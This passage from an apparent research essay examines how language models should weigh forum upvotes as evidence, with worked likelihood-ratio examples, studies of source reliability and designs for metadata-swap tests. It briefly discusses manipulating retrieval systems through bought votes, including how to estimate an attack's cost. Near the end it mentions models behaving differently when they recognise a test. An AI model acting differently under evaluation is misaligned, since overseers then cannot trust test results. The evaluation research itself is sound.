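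A model reads the text as well as the score, so it needs to know what the score adds once it has read the text:

likelihood ratio = P(high score | claim true, this text) / P(high score | claim false, this text)

Suppose that on some forum, 60 percent of true answers and 20 percent of false ones link to official documentation. Voters like links and don't check anything else, so they give high scores to half the answers with a link and a tenth of those without one. High scores go to 34 percent of true answers and 18 percent of false ones, which makes a true answer about 1.9 times as likely as a false one to score high.

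The score's likelihood ratio of 1.9 would be useful to a model that saw only the score. But a model that reads the answer can also see the link, which has a ratio of 3 and raises the model's confidence that the answer is true from 50 to 75 percent. Among answers with a link, true and false ones are equally likely to score high, so the score adds nothing. A model that multiplied 3 by 1.9 would count the link twice and end up 85 percent confident.

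The better a model gets at checking claims, the less weight it should give a score. Its own check leaves less doubt about the claim, and the better it reads the text, the more of the voters' reasons it has already taken into account. Votes remain useful only if they reflect something the model can't see, such as whether the advice worked on hundreds of different computers.

### Agreement counts only if it is independent

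Suppose each upvote were very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.01. If 900 voters had judged independently, a model could multiply their ratios and get about 7,700, enough to turn even odds into near certainty. But voters see earlier votes, read the top answer first and share the same misconceptions, so this calculation can be far off.

When two experts disagree, a beginner can't always choose between them by counting how many other experts support each one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers are no better as evidence than the guru alone. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same place.

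Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Suppose two people, X and Y, both believe a claim. The ratio for their agreement is

P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false) × P(Y believes it | true, and X believes it) / P(Y believes it | false, and X believes it)

The second fraction is what Y adds. A blind follower agrees with X every time, so the fraction is 1 divided by 1. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

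Y's agreement does count if Y would sometimes have noticed that X was wrong. Y might have tested the claim separately, or checked X's reasons for mistakes.

Suppose three comments recommend the same fix, and someone who tests a fix recommends it 60 percent of the time if it works and 30 percent if it doesn't, a ratio of 2. Three independent tests give a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, which takes a model from 50 to 89 percent confidence that the fix works. If the second and third people just copied the first, the ratio stays at 2 and the model should stop at 67 percent.

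Most threads probably fall in between. If the second and third people each have an 80 percent chance of copying the first and otherwise test the fix, each of their comments multiplies the odds by only 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. The model should then be about 70 percent confident, which is much closer to the figure for one comment than to the figure for three independent ones.

Models don't seem to discount repeated evidence on their own. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, models gave a claim more weight when the same account's table appeared twice. A search system could reduce the problem by grouping comments that share wording, a link or an original source, and counting each group once.

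A small group's votes can also be better evidence than a large group's. That could be true here if the four people who upvoted the careful certificate answer had each tested it and understood the risk, while most of the 900 had followed an early favourite. A model usually can't see how people reached their votes, so it has reason to be cautious about both numbers.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general. It could fail, for example, if followers choose their leader well. If people abandon experts whose advice turns out badly, a large following is some evidence that an expert is reliable, even though no follower checks each claim. This could help to justify using author reputation on a site where people lose followers for giving bad advice.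 It gives weaker support for using a post's score, because most voters probably never return to say how the advice turned out.

Community Notes gets some independence among its raters by requiring agreement between people who have usually disagreed in the past, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes. They are less likely to copy each other, though they may still have read the same mistaken news story.

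### When a high score becomes evidence against a claim

Suppose 30 percent of true claims on a forum score high, compared with 20 percent of false ones. The likelihood ratio for a high score is then 30/20, or 1.5.

Sellers then buy high scores for a fifth of all false claims, chosen regardless of the scores those claims would otherwise have had. Of the remaining four fifths, 20 percent still score high, which adds 16 percent of all false claims. In total, 36 percent of false claims now score high, so the ratio is 30/36, or 0.83.

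| False claims with bought scores | False claims that score high | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a high-scoring claim is true, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.5 | 60% |
| One in eight | 30% | 1 | 50% |
| One in five | 36% | 0.83 | 45% |

A high score stops being evidence for a claim when sellers buy scores for one false claim in eight. If they buy scores for a larger share, a high score is evidence against the claim. A model that still gave scores their old weight would be 60 percent confident in claims that are true only 45 percent of the time.

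The result depends on who buys votes. If honest sellers also bought high scores for a fifth of true claims, 44 percent of all true claims would score high and the ratio would be 1.22. A high score would still be evidence that a claim is true, but weaker evidence than before.

A model also shouldn't prefer unpopular claims. In the bottom row of the table, 70 percent of true claims and 64 percent of false ones don't score high, so a low score favors a claim being true by a ratio of only 1.09.

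Nobody knows what share of false claims on any real forum have bought votes. One in five is probably far too high for a whole site, but it could be realistic for a few profitable subjects, such as a new supplement. A single ratio for the whole site would hide this, because it would mostly reflect honest votes on thousands of other subjects.

### The more models trust a score, the more it pays to fake it

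If AI systems start using scores, more sellers will buy votes, because a high score can put a product into a chatbot's answer. The share of bought votes will then rise, making the score worse evidence than it was when the AI company decided to use it.

Marketers already plant text on Reddit because chatbots rely on the site, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI* and TechCentral.ie's *Reddit deploys AI in fight against manipulation by bots* (2026). If models relied on votes, marketers would target those too.

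Moving to another site wouldn't end the problem. When Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell in August 2026, Axios quoted Steve Rubel, an executive at the communications firm Burson, advising brands to be active on many channels because some will be cited more and others less.

Frankel and Kartik, two economists, have worked out how a decision-maker should respond when people can manipulate the data. In Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a search engine is one of the examples. In a simplified version of their model, a website's score is

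score = quality + weight × gaming

"Weight" is how strongly the search engine's ranking depends on the score, from 0 to 1. "Gaming" is how able and willing the site's owner is to raise the score artificially. If the weight is 0, nobody games the score, so it equals quality. The search engine estimates quality by multiplying the score by the weight and adding a constant.

Suppose quality and gaming vary equally across websites and are unrelated. The average squared error, measured in units of the variance in quality, is then

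error = (1 − weight)² + weight⁴

The first term is the loss from underusing real differences in quality. The second is the harm from gaming, which grows quickly because a larger weight both encourages gaming and increases its effect on the ranking.

| How the search engine uses the score | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1.00 |
| Relies on it less than fresh data would suggest | 0.59 | 0.29 |
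| Keeps adjusting the weight to fit fresh data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Trusts it fully, as if nobody were gaming it | 1 | 1.00 |

In this example, trusting the score fully is no better than ignoring it. A company that keeps updating its estimates does much better and settles at a weight of 0.68, which is the weight its data support. But it could do slightly better by committing to 0.59. At that weight there is less gaming, so the score is more informative, and fresh data would seem to justify a weight of 0.74. The company has to stay at 0.59 anyway, because raising the weight would increase gaming and make the score less informative.

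Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, the best policy is to give data less weight than they seem to deserve. This is a reason to distrust scores, but not to ignore them completely.

The example gives upvotes too much weight because it assumes that a score nobody games would measure quality perfectly. But manipulated scores can still separate good websites from bad ones if the good ones can raise their scores more easily.

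The advice also depends on the size of the AI company. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users discounts votes, fewer people will buy them. A small company that discounts votes won't affect the market for fake ones, so it would only lose a little accuracy. Frankel and Kartik make a similar point about banks that use credit scores, and suggest that government intervention could improve the outcome when many competitors rely on the same data.

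### Checking sources against each other

A system can avoid votes altogether by estimating how reliable each source is. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a method called RA-RAG, which compares sources' answers to the same factual questions:

1. A language model writes a separate answer to each question from each source's documents, or "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant.
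2. The system takes the most common answer to each question as provisionally correct.
3. It estimates each source's reliability as the share of its answers that match.
4. It repeats the vote with more weight for reliable sources, and continues until the weights settle.

When a user asks a new question, the system goes down the list from the most reliable source until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them. In one test, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series and one gave November 2017. A simple majority would have chosen 2018, which was wrong. The system chose 2017 because it had estimated that source's reliability at 0.89 and the other two at 0.26 and 0.32.

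Most of the tests used artificial sources. One set had nine, each right either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time. Once more than four were unreliable, simple majority voting became much less accurate, while RA-RAG lost little accuracy.

The researchers also tested the reliability estimates on two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. The method estimated that one politician was right 17.5 percent of the time and the other 53.9 percent, while the true figures were 16.5 and 60.6 percent. For the X account, it estimated 66.0 percent, and the true figure was 73.8 percent. These are good results for an automatic method, but news suits it well because so many outlets cover the same claims.

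Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, which have few sources to compare. It also needs regular updates and can't react quickly if someone hacks a reliable account. Forums would make these problems worse. The artificial tests used 200 questions to estimate reliability, and most people who answer questions about an obscure library have posted far too few answers for that.

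This method also depends on sources being independent. The first round is an ordinary majority vote, so if most sources have copied the same error, the system will start by rewarding them for it. *CrEst* (2025) has the same weakness because it estimates credibility from how similar documents are to one another. ReliabilityRAG, one of the methods compared in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), has it too, because it looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict each other, and five copies of a rumour wouldn't.

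### Credibility labels and background checks

Another approach is to tell the model how credible each document is. In an early example, *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) rated documents as high, medium or low in credibility by relevance, age and source, and trained models to take these ratings into account.

One of their tests used multiple-choice questions about the news, with fake articles making up 75 percent of the material. The model Mistral 7B answered 20.4 percent correctly without labels, 31.5 percent with them and 61.3 percent after training. But the researchers had made the fake articles, so they could label them all correctly. Real labels would contain mistakes that lower accuracy. In a test on three other sets of questions, replacing automatic labels with correct ones raised one trained model's accuracy by an average of 14.4 percentage points.

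The study also tested whether a system should discard documents with low credibility. For the ChatGPT of the time, keeping them with a label worked better on six of seven sets of questions. The exception was questions about recent events, where discarding them raised accuracy from 67.3 to 76.9 percent, probably because it removed out-of-date articles. Three levels of credibility usually worked better than ten. A label such as "high for this community" might therefore be more useful to a model than a raw score of 873, though nobody has tested this with votes.

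These were models from 2023. More recent ones often react strongly to a source's name or rating, as the shopping experiments showed, so getting a model to notice credibility labels may no longer be hard, but the labels still have to be accurate.

A description of the source can carry more information than a label. For *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues collected 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. They took background information on the publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and tried using it in three places.

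| Use of the background information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove pages from unreliable publishers | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Rank passages partly by credibility | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Show the description next to each passage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Showing the description worked best, but it raised accuracy by only about one to two points. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because 486 of the 611 claims were false and a program that called every claim false would have scored 79.5 percent. On a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight, descriptions improved the scores of Llama 3.1 and Mistral by about two points, so they seem to help a little.

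Ranking by credibility made all three models worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy publisher may not have the passage that settles the question, and that a single number leaves out much of what a description contains. Both problems would also affect a search tool that ranked forum answers by karma.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found the opposite when they multiplied each document's relevance by a fixed reliability value for its type of source. This raised the share of suitable documents in the top five from 48 to 72 percent. Their collection had only 120 health documents, and its metadata clearly identified the weak sources. The method can't help when a misleading post looks the same as an honest one, as planted recommendations on a forum usually do.

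Automatic background checks are still unreliable. When Ge and colleagues had a language model write descriptions for publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check didn't cover, the descriptions brought no clear improvement. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a Llama model that correctly rated an unreliable website as low in credibility, but only because it couldn't find any information about the site. It would presumably give an excellent new site the same low rating.

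### Facts, experiences, products and medicine

When a model can check a claim, it should use votes mainly to decide what to check first. It can run the code, do the arithmetic or read the official documentation, and judge the answer on the result. It should also read the comments for objections. Goldman suggests that a beginner who can't follow a technical argument can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. A model can likewise check whether an answer's author replied to warnings in the comments.

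If the model can't check a fact but voters could easily have tried the advice themselves, a recent high score is reasonable evidence. A score shouldn't affect the model's view of whether code is secure unless someone has shown that votes on that subject are informative.

A model should treat personal experiences differently, because it usually can't check them and neither can most voters. Upvotes on a story about a difficult landlord may mean that readers have had similar landlords, or just that the story was well told. The model should present the story as one person's account. It shouldn't count 2,000 upvotes as 2,000 similar cases, or make a general claim about landlords. Several detailed accounts that don't seem copied from each other are better evidence than one popular account, although these can also be fake, as the University of Zurich's comments on r/changemyview were.

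People have the most to gain from buying votes on product advice. A model can use scores and stars as rough evidence of what buyers like, especially for cheap and familiar products with many ratings. It should give them almost no weight when a little-known brand gets sudden praise, and look instead for tests by people with nothing to sell.

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. If published research can differ this much depending on who funds it, an anonymous recommendation with a link to a shop deserves at least as much suspicion.

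A score shouldn't change a model's judgement of whether a medical treatment is safe or effective. There is no good evidence that medical claims with more votes are more accurate, patients often can't tell whether a treatment worked, and mistakes can do serious harm. Sellers also target medical topics, as they did on r/biohackers.

Forums can still help patients by showing what it's like to live with an illness or what to ask a doctor. For treatment, the model should use clinical guidelines and reviews of trials, but it shouldn't assume that official sources all agree. When Li, Padman and Krishnan put real patients' questions about organ transplants to a system that drew on handbooks from several institutions, the answers sometimes depended on which handbook it used (*Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, 2026). In such cases the model should explain the disagreement and suggest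 asking the patient's own transplant team. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly directs models to provide medical information but leave definitive advice to professionals.

### What to tell the user

If a score affected the answer, the model should say so and explain what the score measures. For example, it could accurately write "the most upvoted reply on r/personalfinance recommends this", but not "experts recommend this". "Highly rated" is too vague, because users may think someone has checked the advice.

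The model should mention anything that greatly weakens the score as evidence, such as most of the votes being ten years old or a comment pointing out a serious error. It doesn't need to explain herding every time it cites a forum. If the score played no part in its choice of answer, the model should usually leave it out, since mentioning 900 upvotes makes the answer sound more reliable.

When the model rejects a popular answer, it helps to explain why, because the user may well find that answer anyway. For the certificate question, the model could explain that the most popular reply turns off the check, which removes the error but lets an attacker intercept the connection. It could then give the steps for installing the missing certificate.

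## How can a model's trust in scores be tested?

The most direct test is to show a model the same claim with a high score and with a low one, then compare the change in its confidence with how much more often high-scoring claims are right than low-scoring ones. Nobody seems to have done this with forum votes, though researchers have tried most of the parts separately. The model's reaction is easy to measure, but experts have to check hundreds of claims from each community to find out how large it should be.

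### How far a score moves a model, and how far it should

Suppose a model gives a claim an 85 percent probability of being right when the claim has a high score and 55 percent when it has a low one. The odds are 5.67 and 1.22, so the higher score multiplies the model's odds by 4.6. Experts then check real claims of the same kind and find that 60 percent of the high-scoring ones and 50 percent of the low-scoring ones are right. Those odds are 1.5 and 1, so the higher score should multiply the model's odds by only 1.5.

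Evidence multiplies odds, so the fair way to compare the two changes is by their logarithms:

overreaction ratio = ln(model's change in odds) / ln(warranted change in odds)

Here the ratio is ln 4.6 / ln 1.5, or 1.53 / 0.41, which is about 3.8. It would be 1 for a well-calibrated model and 0 for a model that ignored scores. A ratio of 3.8 means the model gives one high score the weight that almost four independent high scores should get together.

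The ratio can mislead when a score is nearly worthless. For Java security answers, the accepted mark warrants only about a 1.03-fold change. A model that went from 50 to 52 percent in response to it would have moved nearly three times as far as warranted, but the error would hardly matter. A test should therefore also report the excess, which is the model's change divided by the warranted change. The excess is about 3.1-fold in the first example and 1.05-fold in the second.

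Neither number measures general overconfidence. If a model gave the high-scoring claims a 90 percent chance of being right and the low-scoring ones 86 percent, its overreaction ratio would be about 1, even though only 60 percent of the high-scoring claims and 50 percent of the low-scoring ones are right. The Brier score, which compares each probability with the outcome, would show this overconfidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the model whose judgments shifted most in response to evidence also had the worst Brier score.

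*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) used a similar measure. It plotted the observed change in a model's log-odds against the expected change, so perfect updating would give a slope of 1. All the models tested had slopes below 1, and those listed ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. But the paper calculated the expected change from the model's own probabilities, so the test shows whether a model is consistent with itself. A model that wrongly treated karma as excellent evidence could still pass. The models were also small and had no training as assistants.

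People overreact to weak evidence too. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed participants a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. People treated the card as twice as informative as it was when the decks were almost the same, but reacted too little when the decks were very different. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at a likelihood ratio of around 1.5, and most of the ratios researchers have found for forum scores are about that or lower.

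A model that overreacts to karma may therefore just be overreacting to all weak evidence. Giving it the card task as well would help show whether it is.

### The metadata-swap test

A metadata-swap test on forum votes could work like this:

1. Collect claims from several communities, choosing only claims that someone can check without relying on votes. Researchers can run code, ask historians about history and compare product advice with laboratory tests. Some of the communities should have informative votes and others shouldn't.
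2. Make several versions of each claim that differ only in the score. The scores should rise in steps, for example from the 10th percentile of that community to the 50th, 90th and 99th. One version has no score, and another has a meaningless number of similar size, such as a page ID.
3. Show each version in a new conversation, so the model can't see what changed. If two answers appear together, randomise which comes first.
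4. Ask how likely the claim is to be right, and let the model reply that it can't tell.
5. Write down the hypotheses and the analysis before running the test.

A test needs several score levels because models don't always react in proportion. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source and said that the source was right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. Gemma followed the wrong answer in 1.3, 8.8 and 58.6 percent of cases, respectively, and Claude in 2.6, 2.1 and 20.3 percent. A test with only the two lower levels would have suggested that Claude ignored the source's stated accuracy.

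Leaving out the cases where a model declines to answer can reverse a test's result. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model read reports from sources that were right 80 percent of the time. When it used a report, it treated a source described as Black as slightly more reliable than one described as white (0.85 against 0.81). But it declined to use the Black source's report 46 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the white source. When those refusals are counted, the reliability it assigned was 0.69 for the Black source and 0.78 for the white source. Similarly, a model might seem to treat low-scoring comments fairly when it judges them, but often refuse to judge them.

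The version without a score can also show whether seeing any score at all makes a model less confident in its own judgment. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models gave too little weight to their own first opinion once outside evidence arrived. In arithmetic tasks, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, when it should have been 1. If scores have the same effect, even an uninformative one could make a model less sure of what it had worked out from the text. With a weight of 0.4, a model that was 90 percent confident would fall to 71 percent. Comparing high scores with low ones would miss this, because the model would lose confidence in both versions.

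Kawada and Kellis also found that the effect of evidence depends on how likely the model rated the claim beforehand, so a single trust figure for each source isn't enough. Researchers should report the overreaction ratio separately for claims that the model first rated unlikely, uncertain and likely.

### Getting a reliable probability

Models often say they are 100 percent sure, which leaves no room for a higher score to have an effect. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five estimates, each with a weight, and averaged them. Across 15 set-ups, this cut the share of answers at the very ends of the scale by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. In some set-ups it also made the models less responsive to new information, by up to 13.7 points.

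Jhang also found that, in 13 of the 15 set-ups, the same information moved the model less when it began "Someone said that" than when it began "Here is something else you learned". The difference was between 2 and 9 points. A score test should therefore present comments as search tools normally do, and repeat part of the experiment with other wording.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, measured a model's confidence in three ways: by its stated probability, by the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, and by the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. If all three show that a score changes the model's confidence too much, the result probably isn't due to how the researchers measured confidence.

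Asking the model how much weight it gives a score doesn't work well, although it would be simpler. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that when researchers asked a model directly for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

### Finding the warranted change

The swapped scores can't show how much a score should change a model's judgment, because the researchers assigned them without regard to the truth. That estimate has to come from the claims' real scores and account for the text, since a comment's text already gives the model some of the information the voters had.

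The version without a score makes this possible. Researchers can fit a logistic regression to the checked claims:

log-odds that the claim is true = *a* + *b* × (model's log-odds without a score) + *c* × (1 if the real score is high, 0 if it is low)

The middle term stands for everything the model learned from the text. Given that information, a high score should multiply the odds that a claim is true by e^*c*. If voters reward only features the model can already detect, such as links, *c* will be close to zero even though high-scoring claims are more often true. A stronger model gets more from the text, so researchers have to estimate *c* again for each model.

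The test needs about 390 high-scoring claims and 390 low-scoring ones from each community to distinguish 60 percent from 50 percent by the usual standards (a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power). Five communities would need 3,900 claims in total. For a weaker score, with a warranted change of 1.2-fold, a single community would need about 3,800. Fischer and colleagues labelled 1,429 security answers, so the smaller number for one community is realistic for a well-funded team. Controlling for the text could change these figures somewhat.

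Even 780 claims would give only a rough estimate of the overreaction ratio. The 95 percent interval for the warranted change would run from 1.13-fold to 1.99-fold. If the model's own change were 4.6-fold, the overreaction ratio could be anywhere from 2.2 to 12.6. The estimate of the excess would be more precise, between 2.3-fold and 4.1-fold. The test could therefore show convincingly that the model trusts scores too much, but not whether the overreaction ratio is three or ten.

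A simpler version of the test uses an invented forum, so nobody has to label any claims. The prompt states that experts checked a large sample of the forum's claims and found that 60 percent of the high-scoring ones and 50 percent of the low-scoring ones were right. If the text of a claim gives no hint of whether it is right, changing its score from low to high should raise the model's odds that it is right 1.5-fold. If the odds still rise 4.6-fold, ignorance of the forum can't explain the error. This tests whether a model can use a reliability figure, but not whether it knows how reliable a real forum is.

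### The closest existing test

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to this one, using news sites. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a site gave a certain figure and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The 132 sites varied separately in reliability and popularity.

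The models hardly took reliability into account. When the same figure came from two sites, they changed their answer more for the more reliable site only 51 or 52 percent of the time. The size of the change correlated at 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Both correlations are tiny, but models that follow popularity more than reliability could easily do the same with upvotes. Newer and larger models were better at recognising which figures were closer to the truth, but no better at using reliability.

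The study also separated two possible causes, a lack of information about the sites' reliability and a failure to use it. When the researchers asked models to rate each site first, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' real reliability, so the models had some information about it. But changes in the models' answers had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings. A test of forum scores should ask models how often high-scoring comments in a community are right, then check whether their answers reflect these estimates.

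The design measures only whether the models moved more for better sites, not how far they should have moved. It also paired each site with true and false figures regardless of the site's reliability, so ignoring the source didn't make a model less accurate within the experiment. A metadata-swap test would have the same limitation without the separate estimate from real scores.

### AuthorityBench

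Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, tested whether models can tell which sources have authority. The benchmark has three datasets:

- DomainAuth contains 10,000 websites. Each has a label from 0 to 9 based on PageRank, a measure that Google developed of how many important pages link to a site.
- EntityAuth contains 10,000 basketball players, 10,000 films and 2,000 songs. The labels depend on how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page about each.
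- RAGAuth contains 120 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and current affairs. Each comes with ten web pages, a deliberate mix of high and low PageRank.

The researchers tested five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models rated sources one at a time, in pairs or in lists. On the websites, Qwen3 32B achieved the best result by rating sites in pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.75 with the labels. The best results on EntityAuth were 0.90 for films, 0.89 for basketball players and 0.53 for songs.

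Giving a model text from the websites usually made its ratings agree less with the labels. When Qwen3 32B rated websites in lists, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63. But for pairs of sites with similar PageRank, the text raised the model's accuracy from 36 to 75 percent. The 36 percent is worse than guessing, perhaps because the model often gave both sites the same rating.

In the first two datasets, a high mark mostly shows that a model's ratings match popularity. Social media sites have an average label of 6.00, above government sites at 5.68 and educational sites at 5.64, and spotify.com has a label of 0. A model that rated every government site above every social network would lose marks. Yet Yao and colleagues say that social networks have little authority and that the models were right to rate government sites highly. They acknowledge that PageRank misses official sites with few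 links.

EntityAuth has even less to do with credibility. Its instructions are to rate "public recognition, fame, historical significance", so the dataset tests how well a model can judge a film's fame. Ashkinaze and colleagues treated reliance on popularity as a possible error, while these two datasets reward it. A model could do well on them and still accept whatever has the most upvotes.

RAGAuth is a better test because its questions have correct answers that don't depend on PageRank. The models rated the authority of the ten pages by web address alone, then answered using only the top one, three or five. Choosing pages by authority helped all five models. Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 58.3 to 76.7 percent when it used only the top page, but fell to 51.7 percent when it used the most relevant page instead.

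That is good evidence that a model's own idea of a trustworthy site can be useful. But the rise for Qwen3 14B was 22 questions, and the researchers chose subjects where minor sites often spread misinformation. Authority would probably help less with questions that official sites don't answer. The benchmark also can't measure trust in votes, since the 900-vote comment and the 4-vote comment would have the same web address.

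### Unfamiliar communities and bought votes

A remedy might work only on the forums that researchers used to develop it, so they should set some communities aside and test the final version on those. These communities should differ in subject and in how they show scores, because a model that has learned to discount "900 points" might still trust "top 1 percent". There is some reason to hope that a remedy will carry over. When Schuster and colleagues trained a model to resist repeated claims, it kept most of its original source preferences, even for types of source that weren't in the training data.

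Testers should also show the model the same text and score under different community names. A score from r/AskHistorians should affect a good model's trust more than a score at the same percentile in a subreddit for jokes. If both have the same effect, the model isn't using the information it has about the communities.

Researchers can simulate manipulation by raising the scores of some false claims in their own copy of the data. In the earlier example of bought votes, the warranted change between a low and a high score starts at 1.7-fold. It disappears if buyers raise the scores of one false claim in eight, and reverses to 0.76-fold if they raise one in five. The test measures how steadily a model gets worse as manipulation increases if it keeps reacting to scores as before.

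Half of the altered claims could come with signs of cheating, such as 50 votes within ten minutes or an author whose account is two days old. A careful model should give those scores less weight. The test also needs honest newcomers, to check that the model doesn't discount every new account.

Testers can also use the stepped scores to find the smallest number of extra votes that changes the model's answer. Multiplying that number by the market price of a vote gives the rough cost of an attack.

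### Testing a whole search system

Search software may use votes to choose which comments a model reads, and testing only the model would miss this.

Researchers can test a whole system safely by putting a program between an AI agent and the web. The program changes each page before the agent reads it, and nobody else sees the altered copy. Cherep and colleagues did this with shop pages, and Zhang and colleagues did it with search results.

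For votes, the program would replace "4 points" with "900 points". It should also make a second version in which the comment moves to the top of the thread, where a comment with that score would normally be. The difference between the model's answers to the two versions shows how much position matters.

To test whether votes affect the search results, researchers need their own search engine with a saved copy of the forum, because changing a page after the search can't show this. They can then run each question four times: with the real scores throughout, with scores swapped only in the ranking software, with scores swapped only in the text the model reads, and with scores swapped in both. Suppose the system recommends the careful certificate answer 30 percent of the time with the real scores, 35 percent when only the text changes and 70 percent when only the ranking changes. Hiding scores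 from the model would then achieve very little.

The results should show separately how often the system retrieved a comment, cited it and followed its advice.

Testing people on the same altered pages would show whether models trust votes more than human readers do. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a browser extension that replaces a Reddit post and its comments on a participant's own screen, while the address and the rest of the site stay the same. The researchers ran a trial with 219 people and explained the changes to them afterwards.

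Posting false claims on real forums would be more realistic, but researchers shouldn't do it. Someone might act on the claims before the researchers delete them, and AI tools may keep citing them afterwards, as they did with the posts by Liu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues considered live posting ethically unacceptable for similar reasons.

So outsiders can't fully test closed products such as ChatGPT. An audit like Goyal and colleagues' study of Reddit Answers can't show cause and effect. The companies could run the swap themselves or let outside researchers do it.

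### Old answers, disputed claims and models that recognise a test

Because answers go out of date, each claim needs one label for whether it was correct when posted and another for whether it is correct on the day of the test. If high-scoring answers were usually right when posted but aren't now, the voters judged well and the model should discount old votes. If they were never right more often than other answers, the age of the votes isn't the problem.

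Labeling mistakes make models look worse than they are. If experts mislabel a random tenth of the claims, the high-scoring claims in the first example will seem right 58 percent of the time instead of 60, while the low-scoring ones will stay at 50. The estimated overreaction ratio rises from 3.8 to about 4.8, though the model hasn't changed. At least two experts should check each claim, and someone should recheck a sample of the labels before every new round of tests.

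When experts disagree about a claim, researchers can measure how much a score influences the model, but they have no agreed answer for judging how much influence is right. These claims therefore belong in a separate group. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which fictional informants with known track records give natural or spiritual explanations of the same event. The task doesn't define either explanation as correct, so the study doesn't count it as an error if a model gives an informant's record less weight for spiritual claims. For disputed forum claims, a reasonable aim is for the model to report the disagreement, whichever side has more votes.

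Imran and colleagues mention that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might recognise a dangerous answer with exactly 900 points as a test and ignore a score it would normally follow. Ordinary questions, realistic scores and complete pages make this less likely. A company could also look for real pages that its system retrieved both before and after the score changed, and compare the system's answers. If the score has a much larger effect on those answers than on answers in the test, the test isn't measuring normal behaviour.

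A model may also have memorized a popular thread, including its real score, from its training data. Recent posts avoid this problem but are harder to label. Invented claims avoid it too, but they have no real votes to use in estimating how much change a score warrants.

### Judging the remedies

Researchers should judge a remedy mainly by the model's accuracy and Brier scores in communities they didn't use to develop it. A weaker reaction to displayed scores isn't enough, because hiding the scores reduces that reaction to zero by definition, even where votes are good evidence.

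| Remedy | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide scores from the model | Accuracy holds up even where votes are informative | Accuracy falls there, or ranking by votes still decides the answers |
| Tell the model to ignore scores | Scores stop affecting its answers, and it doesn't decline more often | It stops mentioning votes, but they still affect its answers |
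| Ask it to rate the source first | The overreaction ratio moves closer to 1 in most communities | The ratings are good, but the answers don't follow them |
| Shrink every reaction by a fixed factor | Brier scores improve in new communities | A factor that suits one forum makes another worse |
| Label how informative each community's votes are | The model reacts more where votes are better evidence | Mistaken labels do more harm than raw scores |
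| Train on examples where scores don't predict the truth | Overreaction falls in new communities and formats | The model also ignores scores that are informative |

In the news-site experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, asking models to rate the source first raised the correlation between a site's reliability and the change in the model's answer to 0.09, which is still very low. Telling models to combine the evidence in the best possible way also made them take more account of reliability, but they abandoned correct answers more often.

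In some of Kawada and Kellis's tests, models correctly judged a suggested answer to be invalid and then used it at least 93 percent of the time. Asking a model to check a claim before using its score could fail in a similar way. A test has to include the final answer, because a good check may not affect it.

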